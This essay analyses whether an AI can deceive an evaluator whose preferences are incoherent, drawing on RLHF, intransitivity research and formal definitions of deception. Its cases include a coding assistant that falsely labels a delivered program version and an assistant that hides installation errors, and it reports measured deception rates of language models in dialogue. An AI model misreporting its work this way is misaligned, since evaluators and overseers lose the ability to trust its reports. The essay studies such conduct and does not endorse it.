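# Whether an AI can deceive an evaluator whose preferences are incoherent

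## The question, and the kinds of incoherent preference

An AI system deceives its evaluator, roughly, when it misleads the person or group whose judgements developers use to assess or train it. Some accounts of deception define misleading an evaluator as giving her a false belief. Others define it as leading her to make a worse choice or overestimate how good an outcome is, judged by her own preferences. That standard becomes doubtful when her preferences contradict one another. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no fact about which of them she wants, and it is then unclear what an AI could mislead her about.

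The question matters for AI because much of its training relies on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, people pick the output they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that gives every output a single score, then adjust the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring outputs (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*).

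The fitting step needs an assumption about how value turns into choice. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write it as

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))).

Here s and s′ are two courses of events, and G is the return function, which gives the value the method assigns to a whole course of events on the evaluator's behalf. The positive number β sets how reliably she picks the better one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. She is equally likely to pick either when their returns are equal, and almost always picks the better one when the gap is large. If the formula holds and she sees everything that happened, enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant. The formula allows for inconsistent choices only as noise around one fixed scale of value. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not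 choose this way and call the assumption optimistic.

An evaluator's preferences are coherent when a single ranking of the options could produce them, however the options are worded or ordered. At a minimum, they must be transitive, meaning that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that transitivity is necessary for a scale that gives preferred options higher numbers, and with finitely many options it is also sufficient. If her preferences run in a circle, no such scale exists, so no return function can represent them.

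### A program in three versions

Suppose a coding assistant can deliver version a, b or c of a program. The evaluator prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each 70% of the time. The 70% is her true rate, not an estimate from a few trials. The assistant delivers version c and tells her it is version a, and she believes it.

Has she been deceived, and about what? She certainly has a false belief about which version she received. Whether she has lost anything is harder to say, because her preferences support both answers. She usually takes c when offered a and c side by side, so the swap gave her the one she would probably have picked. But she also usually takes a over b and b over c, which puts c two steps below a.

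An evaluator can show a pattern like hers without being confused. Tversky describes an employer who cares most about applicants' intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores, and so goes by experience when the scores are close. Suppose the evaluator judges programs in a similar way, going by speed when the speeds differ by more than one point and by clarity otherwise. Suppose also that versions a, b and c score 2, 3 and 4 for speed and 6, 4 and 2 for clarity. She chooses a over b and b over c, because in each pair the speeds are close and the first is clearer, but she chooses c over a because c is two points faster. If she sometimes lapses in applying the rule, she behaves much like the evaluator in the example.

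### Other ways to be incoherent

Preferences can be incoherent because they are cyclic or because they are frame-dependent. Frame-dependent preferences change with the description of the options, even when the information is the same. For example, an evaluator might accept a patch when the summary reads "passes 95 of 100 tests" but reject it when the summary reads "fails 5 of 100 tests", so the same option has two different places in her ranking.

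Stated and revealed preferences can also conflict. For example, an evaluator might write that she wants short answers but repeatedly pick the longer one in comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the training methods, lists the tendency to prefer longer answers among the common sources of error in preference data. This treats her choices as the mistake, but one could equally conclude that she was wrong about her own taste.

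Incoherence can also appear in a group whose members are all coherent. Take three raters of the same program, with these rankings from best to worst:

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | a, b, c |
| Second | b, c, a |
| Third | c, a, b |

The first and third raters put a above b, the first and second put b above c, and the second and third put c above a. Each comparison goes two to one, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can represent the majority preferences of a set of raters if and only if there is no such cycle. They also show that if at least three raters each draw a strict ranking at random, with better-liked responses more likely to come first, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This result depends heavily on the number of responses. With three raters, three responses and all six rankings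 equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or under 6%.

### Error, drift and missing preferences

Random error differs from incoherence. An evaluator who ranks a above b above c but sometimes slips still has a ranking, so there is a fact about what she wants. If she slips less than half the time, she will choose a over c in most trials. The evaluator in the example chooses a over c only 30% of the time, so this ranking doesn't fit her. No other ranking does either, because each contradicts at least one of her three majority choices.

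An evaluator's preferences may look incoherent only because her ranking changes from day to day. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic who always meets her student at the place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many meetings, she picks the first place over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two thirds of the time, even though her preferences on any given day are transitive.

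There is a test for this. At any moment when a person ranks a above b and b above c, she also ranks a above c. The first two preferences must hold together at least P(ab) + P(bc) − 1 of the time, where P(ab) is the rate at which she chooses a over b, and so P(ac) cannot be smaller than that. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

P(ab) + P(bc) − P(ac) ≤ 1.

The academic's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest total that passes. The evaluator's rates give 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which fails, so no mixture of rankings could produce her choices.

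Preferences can also be incomplete without being contradictory. A person may have no preference between two programs because she has never thought about how they differ. Most experiments and many rating tasks hide this lack of preference by making her choose. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that people who lack a preference will choose each option about half the time, and that rates near one half easily produce spurious majority cycles in small samples.

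### Whether people are really like this

Tversky tried to produce cycles in the laboratory. He built five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and showed the probabilities as sectors of a disc, without numbers. He expected some people to choose by payoff between neighbouring gambles, ignoring the small difference in probability, but to choose by probability between gambles far apart. He pretested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned this way. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, over five weekly sessions. One participant took the higher payoff in 75 to 85% of the choices between neighbours, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had majority choices that violated transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test.

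Regenwetter and colleagues later challenged this finding, arguing that a majority cycle can come from shifting rankings, as with the academic. When they reanalysed the data with the triangle inequality, only one of the eight participants violated it significantly. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles, and found one person with significant violations.

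Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, restored some of the evidence for intransitive preferences. They pooled Tversky's data with four replications, for a total of 116 participants, 26 of whom took only a pretest. For 27 participants, their Bayesian comparison strongly favoured a model that violates the triangle inequality. Conventional tests found violations in 18.

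Results for other gambles are also mixed. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, presented each choice repeatedly to estimate its error rate and found that few people repeated an intransitive pattern. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. When Birnbaum (2021) gave 22 people choices of that design, 60 times each, most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive patterns at least part of the time. A minority of people do seem to have stable cycles, though researchers have mostly found them by designing options to produce them.

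There is stronger evidence for preference reversals, in which two ways of asking for the same preference give opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

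Carelessness cannot explain these reversals, because under the error model closest to the data they should have been equally common in both directions. Participants instead chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of responses, and did the opposite in 3.1%. In a further experiment with real payouts, 11 of 14 participants reversed in the predicted direction at least some of the time. The experimenter explained to the most stubborn of them how he could exploit the pattern with what economists call a money pump. He could sell a participant the long shot at her own price, swap it for the safe bet she prefers, buy that back at her lower price, and start again. Three participants changed their answers only after hearing this, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals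 among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Judging an AI's outputs is quite different from choosing between gambles. In a closer case, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings used for RLHF. They found that the inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions, so it was not just random error. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency need not mean that raters have contradictory preferences, though, since they also argue that many raters answer without holding any opinion.

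### What an evaluator can be misled about

An AI can mislead an evaluator about the world. It can give her the wrong version of a program or, in an example from Lang and colleagues, hide the error messages from a failed installation so that she thinks too highly of the attempt. It can also mislead her about how good an outcome is for her, such as by leading her to expect that a program will suit her needs when it will not. And it can mislead her about what she wants, by telling her that she has always favoured a. People can be wrong about their own preferences even when nobody misleads them. When Tversky explained transitivity to his participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

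In the running example, the false statement is about the world, and the evaluator could expose it by comparing two files, without consulting her preferences. She could be wrong about how good the outcome is for her only if there were a fact about whether a is better for her than c. If her preferences determine that fact, they support two conflicting answers.

The difficulty can be put as an argument:

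1. Being deceived requires a fact that one is misled about.
2. When an AI deceives an evaluator, the relevant fact is what she wants.
3. An evaluator with incoherent preferences has no such fact about what she wants.
4. So an evaluator with incoherent preferences cannot be deceived.

The conclusion is hard to accept for someone who has just received c labeled as a. Premise 2 conflicts with belief-based accounts, on which deceiving someone means causing her to have false or less accurate beliefs. On these accounts, the relevant fact can be which version the assistant delivered, and that fact exists whatever she prefers.

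Preference-based accounts identify or measure deception by how much worse off the evaluator ends up, or how much she overestimates an outcome, according to her own preferences. Defenders of these accounts therefore need something close to premise 2 and have to resist premise 3. They have some room to do so because incoherence can be local. The evaluator may have cyclic preferences over a, b and c and still consistently prefer each of them to a program that deletes her files.

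## Deception as causing false beliefs

Supporters of belief-based accounts disagree about what deception requires besides a false belief. Some of these requirements involve goals or choices, which raises the question of whether they can be met when the evaluator's preferences are incoherent.

### The traditional definition

According to one dictionary definition, to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), explains that this is too broad, since a white object would then deceive people whenever it looked red in a certain light. On the traditional definition, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing her to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

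Each clause of the definition excludes some cases. The deceiver must cause a belief, so a lie that nobody believes does not deceive. The belief must also be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, thinking that this is untrue, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about the hiding place. The word "intentionally" excludes misunderstandings, such as when someone announces a talk on the philosopher David Lewis and a listener expects one on C. S. Lewis. The last clause excludes honest mistakes, such as when a person passes on a falsehood she believes.

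The definition doesn't require a statement, let alone a false one. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday, or greet a celebrity by first name so that bystanders think the two are friends.

Philosophers have proposed changes to almost every clause of the definition. Some think it is enough that the deceiver does not believe the falsehood, as when a man with no idea whether a bridge is safe convinces someone that it is. Others also count causing someone to keep a false belief. Mahon describes a stricter version that requires the deceiver to supply evidence, which rules out implanting a false belief by brain surgery. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed the broadest version in 1977. It includes making someone lose a true belief, preventing her from gaining one, letting any of these things happen, and doing so unintentionally. Mahon points out that one can resist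 part of this because ignorance differs from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga.

These versions all concern the deceiver's conduct and state of mind, the other person's beliefs, and the facts, but none mentions what the other person wants. The traditional definition even covers infants and perhaps dogs, provided that they can have beliefs, and applying it doesn't require establishing how they rank options.

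### Definitions written for AI

The traditional definition is harder to apply to AI because researchers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the issue by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), describes it as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. Its formal definition draws on signalling theory from animal research, where researchers also have to identify deception without being able to ask the deceiver about its intentions.

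Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep belief and intention but define both through behaviour. They illustrate this with a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target gains 1 by attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

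On their definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. The target holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. So it believes the signaller is strong, and one time in ten this belief is false.

An agent intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, that is, if it would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway. A weak signaller that was guaranteed not to be attacked would retreat, for a payoff of 3. It defends, for a payoff of 2, only to prevent the attack, so it intends to influence the target's decision.

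Ward and colleagues then define deception by three conditions:

1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes a proposition that is false.
3. The signaller does not believe that proposition.

The weak signaller meets all three conditions. It meets the third because it defends whether it is strong or weak. A submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel does not deceive a crew that mishears it, because it did not intend the false belief. A tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out fails the third condition. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate these definitions and emphasise that they refer only to what agents do. They credit the definitions to a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli.

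### Deception and honest error

Suppose Mary's phone shows the wrong date and she tells John that it is Tuesday. He makes fun of her, so she shows him the phone to save face, and he comes to believe her. In a 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann uses this case to argue that behavioural definitions cannot reliably separate deception from error. By "behavioural" he means definitions that leave out any belief-like or desire-like state of the deceiver.

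He has two proposals from 2025 in mind. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs about a question away from those she would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung calls a system capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs through behaviour that occurs because those beliefs serve its goals. Mary's conduct fits both descriptions, though she has only made a mistake. Thormann gives a similar example with a language model that has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. The model tells a user this and links to a forum post as proof, and the user believes it.

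Thormann acknowledges that neither proposal was meant as a full definition of deception. His objection also does not apply to Ward and colleagues, who infer both the deceiver's and the target's beliefs from behaviour. If the model acts throughout as though the emoji exists, it fails their third condition, as the umpire does.

His own definition requires the deceiver to have internal states that work like beliefs and desires, which combine flexibly to produce behaviour that would achieve the desired result if the belief were true. Even a thermostat has such states, though only about temperature. An AI strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false, believes the opposite itself, and acts as it does because it wants her to have the false belief and expects its behaviour to cause it.

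Whether the AI has deceived the evaluator or made an error therefore depends on the AI, not the evaluator. If the coding assistant delivered version c as version a because someone had swapped the file names, the evaluator would have the same false belief, but the assistant would have misled her by mistake. Her preferences, coherent or not, don't help distinguish the two cases.

### Degrees of false belief

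Ward and colleagues admit that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than using a continuous measure. An evaluator may be 60% confident that she has version a, and an AI can raise or lower her confidence without making her certain either way.

In Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), a sender who knows the true state of the world chooses a message, and a receiver updates her beliefs after reading it. The message is deceptive if, given how the sender expects the receiver to respond, it leaves her beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Deception is therefore independent of lying, which Sobel defines as sending a message whose accepted meaning is false. A carefully chosen true message can deceive the receiver, and she may see through a lie without being deceived. A receiver who ignores every message cannot be deceived, because her beliefs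 are the same whichever message is sent.

The receiver in Sobel's model has preferences, but his definition of deception does not use them. Sobel names the consequences separately, using "damage" for messages that lead the receiver to worse decisions and "bluffs" for deceptions that benefit the sender.

Sobel's definition also covers some withholding of information, because it compares a message with the best one available. Suppose the assistant knows that the program is version c but says only that it is b or c. This statement is true and may improve the evaluator's beliefs, but it leaves them further from the truth than "it is c" would have. Mahon might say that the assistant has withheld information from her without deceiving her.

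### Measuring false belief in conversations

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, developed a measure of deception based on how far a listener's beliefs move away from the truth. One language model plays the speaker, who knows a list of facts, and another plays the listener. The researchers write the facts as a list φ of ones and zeros, for true and false. They have a language model estimate the listener's beliefs about the same facts before the conversation, b₀, and after the speaker's last utterance, bₙ. The score, called belief misalignment, is

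(1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖),

where n is the number of utterances by the speaker and ‖·‖ adds up the differences fact by fact. A positive score means that the listener ended further from the truth than she began.

The researchers generated more than 24,000 conversations across four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on energy levels, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over books, hats and balls. In one of the charity conversations, the worker says nothing false but avoids the charity's weak points. The researchers estimate that the donor is wrong about two of the five facts at the start and four at the end, which gives a score of 0.25, while a count of deceptive statements gives zero.

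Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings. The correlation was 0.738 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction, and 0.609 for a count of false statements. The gap between the first two correlations is small for a sample of 60. Still, the ratings suggest that people judge deception at least partly by its effect on the listener's beliefs, and not only by whether each sentence is true.

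Abdulhai and colleagues state that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being instructed to. This figure matches the average of a judge model's verdicts on individual utterances (0.263), not belief misalignment. They also report a rate of 43% for models trained with RLHF, but this appears to be an average misalignment score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not a share of turns.

The rescaling matters because raw scores in the housing task run from about −1 to 0.5. If the researchers stretched that range evenly, a listener whose accuracy did not change would score about 0.67. The task's average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers typically ended closer to the truth than they began. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how often they deceive. In the housing task, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.67, against 0.20 for the version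 without that training. In the nutrition task, instruction tuning lowered the score of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 0.44 to 0.13. A model trained with belief misalignment as a penalty scored 0.11 in the housing task, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model. These are all older models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Thormann's objection applies to this measure because the formula does not include the speaker's beliefs. The problem is smaller in these tasks, where the speaker's instructions list the true facts. The formula also omits what the listener wants. Abdulhai and colleagues gave their simulated buyers all 32 combinations of wanted and unwanted features, but these preferences could affect a score only by changing what the two models said or what the buyer came to believe.

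### The wrong version of the program

In the running example, the evaluator believes that version c is version a. If the assistant knows it delivered c and intends her to believe it is a, it has deceived her under the traditional definition. This holds whether she ranks a above b above c, ranks them in reverse, or, as in the example, makes choices that fit no ranking.

She is also wrong about more than the file's name. If she knows how the versions score for speed and clarity, she now thinks her program is slower and much clearer than it is.

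The behavioural definition gives the same answer, though the argument takes more steps. In the games Ward and colleagues describe, each agent maximises a utility function, and an evaluator with cyclic preferences has no such function. But their definition of belief depends only on what she does and what she would do if she knew more. Suppose she can keep her program or swap it for program b. She thinks she has program a and keeps it 70% of the time, as she would if she knew it was a. If she knew it was c, she would keep it only 30% of the time. Her behaviour fits the belief that she has a, at least if incoherent choices can reveal definite beliefs.

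To compare the graded definitions on the same case, suppose she starts out thinking the three versions are equally likely and takes whatever the assistant tells her at face value. The table shows her beliefs after each of three possible messages when the program is in fact c.

| Message | Her probabilities for a, b and c | Belief misalignment | Deceptive on Sobel's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
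| "It is a" | 1, 0, 0 | +2/3 | Yes |
| "It is b or c" | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/3 | Yes |
| "It is c" | 0, 0, 1 | −4/3 | No |

Sobel's definition and belief misalignment classify the vague message differently because Sobel compares it with the best available message, while Abdulhai and colleagues compare the evaluator's later beliefs with her earlier ones. This difference does not depend on her preferences.

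Frame-dependent preferences are harder for belief-based accounts to handle. The evaluator accepts a patch when the summary gives the number of passed tests but rejects it when the summary gives the number of failed ones, though she has the same information either way. An AI that always picks the first wording changes her decision without giving her a false belief, so on these accounts it has not deceived her, though it may have manipulated her. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they tested may miss manipulative framing.

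### Trivial falsehoods

Suppose the assistant says it saved the file at 3:02 when it knows it saved it at 3:04. The evaluator believes this but doesn't care about the difference. On the traditional definition, this is deception just as much as hiding a failed test is. Critics can object that a useful account should pick out the falsehoods that matter, and that what matters depends on the evaluator's preferences.

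One reply is to accept the result. Mahon separates what deception is from when it is wrong, and he treats white lies as lies even though they are harmless. On this view, the assistant has deceived her about the time, but the deception is no cause for concern.

That reply is less helpful to someone building a measure, who must decide which facts to list. Abdulhai and colleagues chose five facts about each house and describe such features as ones the listener cares about. They also count every fact equally, which hides a problem they raise themselves. Suppose a seller falsely says that a small house is big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has many bedrooms. Her belief about the size is now less accurate, but her belief about the bedrooms is more accurate. Whether the lie leaves her worse informed overall depends on how much weight each fact gets, and her priorities are the obvious source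 of those weights.

Ward and colleagues exclude most trivial falsehoods in another way. On their definition, if an evaluator would act the same way knowing the true time, she does not believe the false one, so she is not deceived. But this makes whether she is deceived depend on her choices. An evaluator who would keep the program whichever version it was could not be deceived about the version, at least as far as that decision goes. This seems wrong if she sincerely thinks it is version a.

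Which facts matter to an evaluator still depends on her preferences, but those preferences need not be coherent. A fact matters to her if changing it would change at least one of her choices. In the running example, speed and clarity pass this test because her preference cycle comes from how she uses them. The test doesn't require a ranking of the three programs. We could also avoid relying on her choices by fixing a question in advance, as Tarsney does, and counting only beliefs that bear on it. Cyclic preferences may not settle how much worse a mistake about speed is than a mistake about clarity. So the objection has some force against measures of how badly an AI has deceived someone, but much less against a judgment that it has deceived them.

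### Benefits to the deceiver

Some belief-based definitions mention goals. Park and colleagues refer to an outcome that the AI pursues, and the 2025 survey *AI Deception* refers to a benefit to the AI. These definitions might therefore seem to depend on preferences after all.

The relevant preferences are the AI's. Suppose that developers train the assistant on the evaluator's comparisons, so that it gains whenever she picks its program, c. If the rival program is b, c wins 30% of the time when described honestly and 70% of the time when presented as a, so the false label benefits the assistant. If the rival is a, c wins 70% of the time under its own name, which is more often than it would win if the false label made her think both programs were the same version. Whether lying benefits the assistant therefore depends on the rival, but her choice rates determine the answer in each comparison,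 without requiring her to have a ranking of the programs.

But a definition that required an actual benefit would, oddly, count the same false label, believed in the same way, as deception against b but not against a. Requiring only an intended benefit would avoid this, as long as the assistant's goals are definite enough for it to intend one. If its goals were cyclic, there might be no fact about which outcome benefits it, and it would have the same problem as the evaluator. Sobel's definition avoids this problem because he treats a benefit to the sender as part of bluffing, not deception.

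## Deception as leading someone to a worse choice

Some researchers define or measure deception by what a listener goes on to do and how well it turns out for her. Part of their case is that checking whether statements are literally true isn't enough, and *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Speakers almost always have to leave something out. True statements can mislead, and a false one can bring a listener closer to the truth if she started with a worse mistake. Finally, a statement can make her beliefs less accurate but still lead her to act more in line with her goals.

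*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) gives an example of a misleading truth from advertising. Kellogg claimed, citing a study, that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. US regulators argued that the claim was misleading, though not literally false. Half of the study's subjects had shown no increase in attention.

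The first three reasons count against judging deception sentence by sentence, but not against belief-based accounts, which judge it by the listener's resulting beliefs. Only the fourth requires considering the listener's goals. Suppose an evaluator always saves her work ten minutes later than she plans to. The server will shut down at 5:15, but the assistant tells her 5:00. She plans to save at 5:00, does so at 5:10 and loses nothing. Had she known the true time, she would have saved at 5:25, too late. The assistant has deceived her for her own good on a belief-based account, but hasn't deceived her on an account based only on the outcome.

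In some preference-based accounts, deception depends on whether the evaluator overrates an outcome, as in Lang and colleagues' "deceptive inflation". In others, it depends on whether she makes a worse choice.

### Gains at the receiver's expense

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted an account of deception that would cover animals too simple to have intentions, and even bacteria. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, for example, copy the mating signals of another genus and eat the males that respond. In a 2010 book, he called a signal deceptive if it is misleading, if the sender uses it systematically, and if it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". A signal is misleading if it raises the receiver's probability for something false or lowers it for something true.

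Fallis and Lewis illustrate this in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* with one of Skyrms's games, retold as a story about mating animals. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3. She sends a signal about her type, and the male chooses where they mate. The table gives her payoff first and his second.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
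| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the shared signal knows that the female is equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious. He chooses the beach, which guarantees him a payoff of 8, because dry land or water would give him 10 only half the time.

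When the female is amphibious, the shared signal is misleading because it raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. To determine who gains and who loses, Skyrms compares the outcome with what would have happened if the male had known her type. He would have chosen the water, and the payoffs would have been 2 for her and 10 for him. With the signal, she gets 10 and he gets 8, so the signal is deceptive.

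Fallis and Lewis agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they think Skyrms defines both parts badly. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and a player turns over the third cup and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of these possibilities is false, but the player has learned something and has not been misled. The shared mating signal works the same way, since it only rules out an aquatic female. The statement that a program is "b or c" when it is c also works this way.

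Fallis and Lewis argue that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Once the fireflies' signalling has settled into a stable pattern, the mating signal correctly indicates to a male that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, without changing the odds between them. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward consequence that the predator's signal is then sneaky but no longer deceptive.

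Skyrms uses the sender's benefit to show that a misleading signal is no accident, the role intention plays in the traditional definition. Fallis and Lewis reply that his baseline, what the sender would earn if the receiver knew the truth, is the wrong one for this purpose. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 against a baseline of 0, but an uninformative signal would have earned her 12, so sending the misleading one could easily be a mistake. The baseline can also exclude real deception. In another game, a sender who has no signal for her true type earns 5 if she misleads the receiver and 2 if she doesn't. Skyrms's account does not count this as deception, because she would have earned 10 if the receiver had known the truth.

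They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose something. People often deceive others for their own good, as with white lies, and the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender misleads him. Skyrms doubted that this requirement mattered much, but it matters a lot for an incoherent evaluator, because it is the only part of Skyrms's definition that concerns how well the receiver does by his own preferences. Without it, the account is a belief-based one that also requires the sender to benefit.

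### Deceptive signals in fair arrangements

A receiver can lose from one signal but still gain from the signaling system as a whole. Without any signals, the males in the mating game would do best by always choosing the water, for an average payoff of 6.7. When terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, the males average 8.7.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats the sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel, each with its own measure of how bad errors are. An arrangement is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The efficient arrangement that suits females best gives them an average payoff of 10 and males 8.7, while the one that suits males best gives females 4.7 and males 10. Martínez considers the arrangement halfway between, which gives females 7.3 and males 9.3. Under this compromise, terrestrial females mate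 on the beach 70% of the time and amphibious females 30%.

Suppose each signal in the compromise corresponds to one place. The beach signal then comes from a terrestrial female 70% of the time and from an amphibious one 30% of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, it lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 33% to 30%. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2, and the male's is 8 instead of 10. The signal is deceptive on Skyrms's account and misleading by the accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis discuss. Yet a mediator trying to be fair to both sides could have designed this arrangement.

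Martínez doesn't deny that such signals are deceptive, but he denies that the senders exploit anyone. He acknowledges that the compromise is not an equilibrium, so at least one side could gain by departing from it. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, an online forum reply, argues that signals designed to convey what matters for a decision still differ from signals designed to control the decision. But this distinction concerns the signals' purpose rather than how well the receiver does.

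### Damage

Sobel keeps the receiver's losses separate from deception and calls them damage. A message m is damaging in a state of the world θ if the sender could have sent another message n such that

U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)).

Here y(m) is what the receiver does after message m, and U is her utility, a number measuring how good the result is for her. The definition covers only harm that comes from the choice of message. Someone who divides a sum of money and keeps most of it makes the other person worse off, but not through a message. A receiver who does the same thing whatever she hears cannot suffer damage under this definition.

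Deception can occur without damage. The assistant that gives a false shutdown time deceives the evaluator but leaves her better off, and Sobel mentions a doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis to protect a patient. Deception and damage occurred together when Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as safe for the environment but equipped them with illegal devices to defeat emissions tests. In Sobel's analysis, the deception was that buyers thought the cars were environmentally friendly, and the damage was that they bought the wrong car. He proves that deception and damage occur together for particular kinds of preferences.

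### Regret

Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) instead make the loss part of their measure of deception. In their model, a listener starts with prior beliefs, updates them after hearing the speaker, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the reward she would have received by acting on her prior beliefs, minus the reward she receives after the conversation:

Regret = Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ⁰)] − Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ)].

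Here s is the true state of the world, r is the listener's reward, aₜ⁰ is the action she would have taken at step t on her prior beliefs, and aₜ is the action she takes after hearing the speaker. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. The paper's printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts its text, so the equation above follows the text.

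Suppose that visiting a house is worth 2 to a buyer if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't. Given her prior beliefs, she would stay at home and get 0. The seller falsely tells her that the house has a garage, so she visits and gets −1. Her regret is 0 − (−1) = 1, so the seller counts as deceptive. If the subtraction were done in the order printed, her regret would be −1 and the seller would count as altruistic.

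Regret and damage use different baselines. Suppose an agent tells the buyer about a suitable house but hides a better one. She does better than she would have at home, so her regret is negative and the agent counts as altruistic. But on Sobel's definition the message is damaging, because a fuller one would have led her to the better house. Sobel considers using prior beliefs as a baseline, but points out that a message could then count as deceptive without influencing the listener's beliefs, and that a speaker might sometimes have no way to avoid deceiving her.

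Regret can also classify an honest statement as deceptive. Suppose an agent truthfully tells a buyer that a house has four bedrooms. The buyer visits and finds that the house is next to a noisy railway, which the agent didn't know about. She would have been better off staying at home, so her regret is positive.

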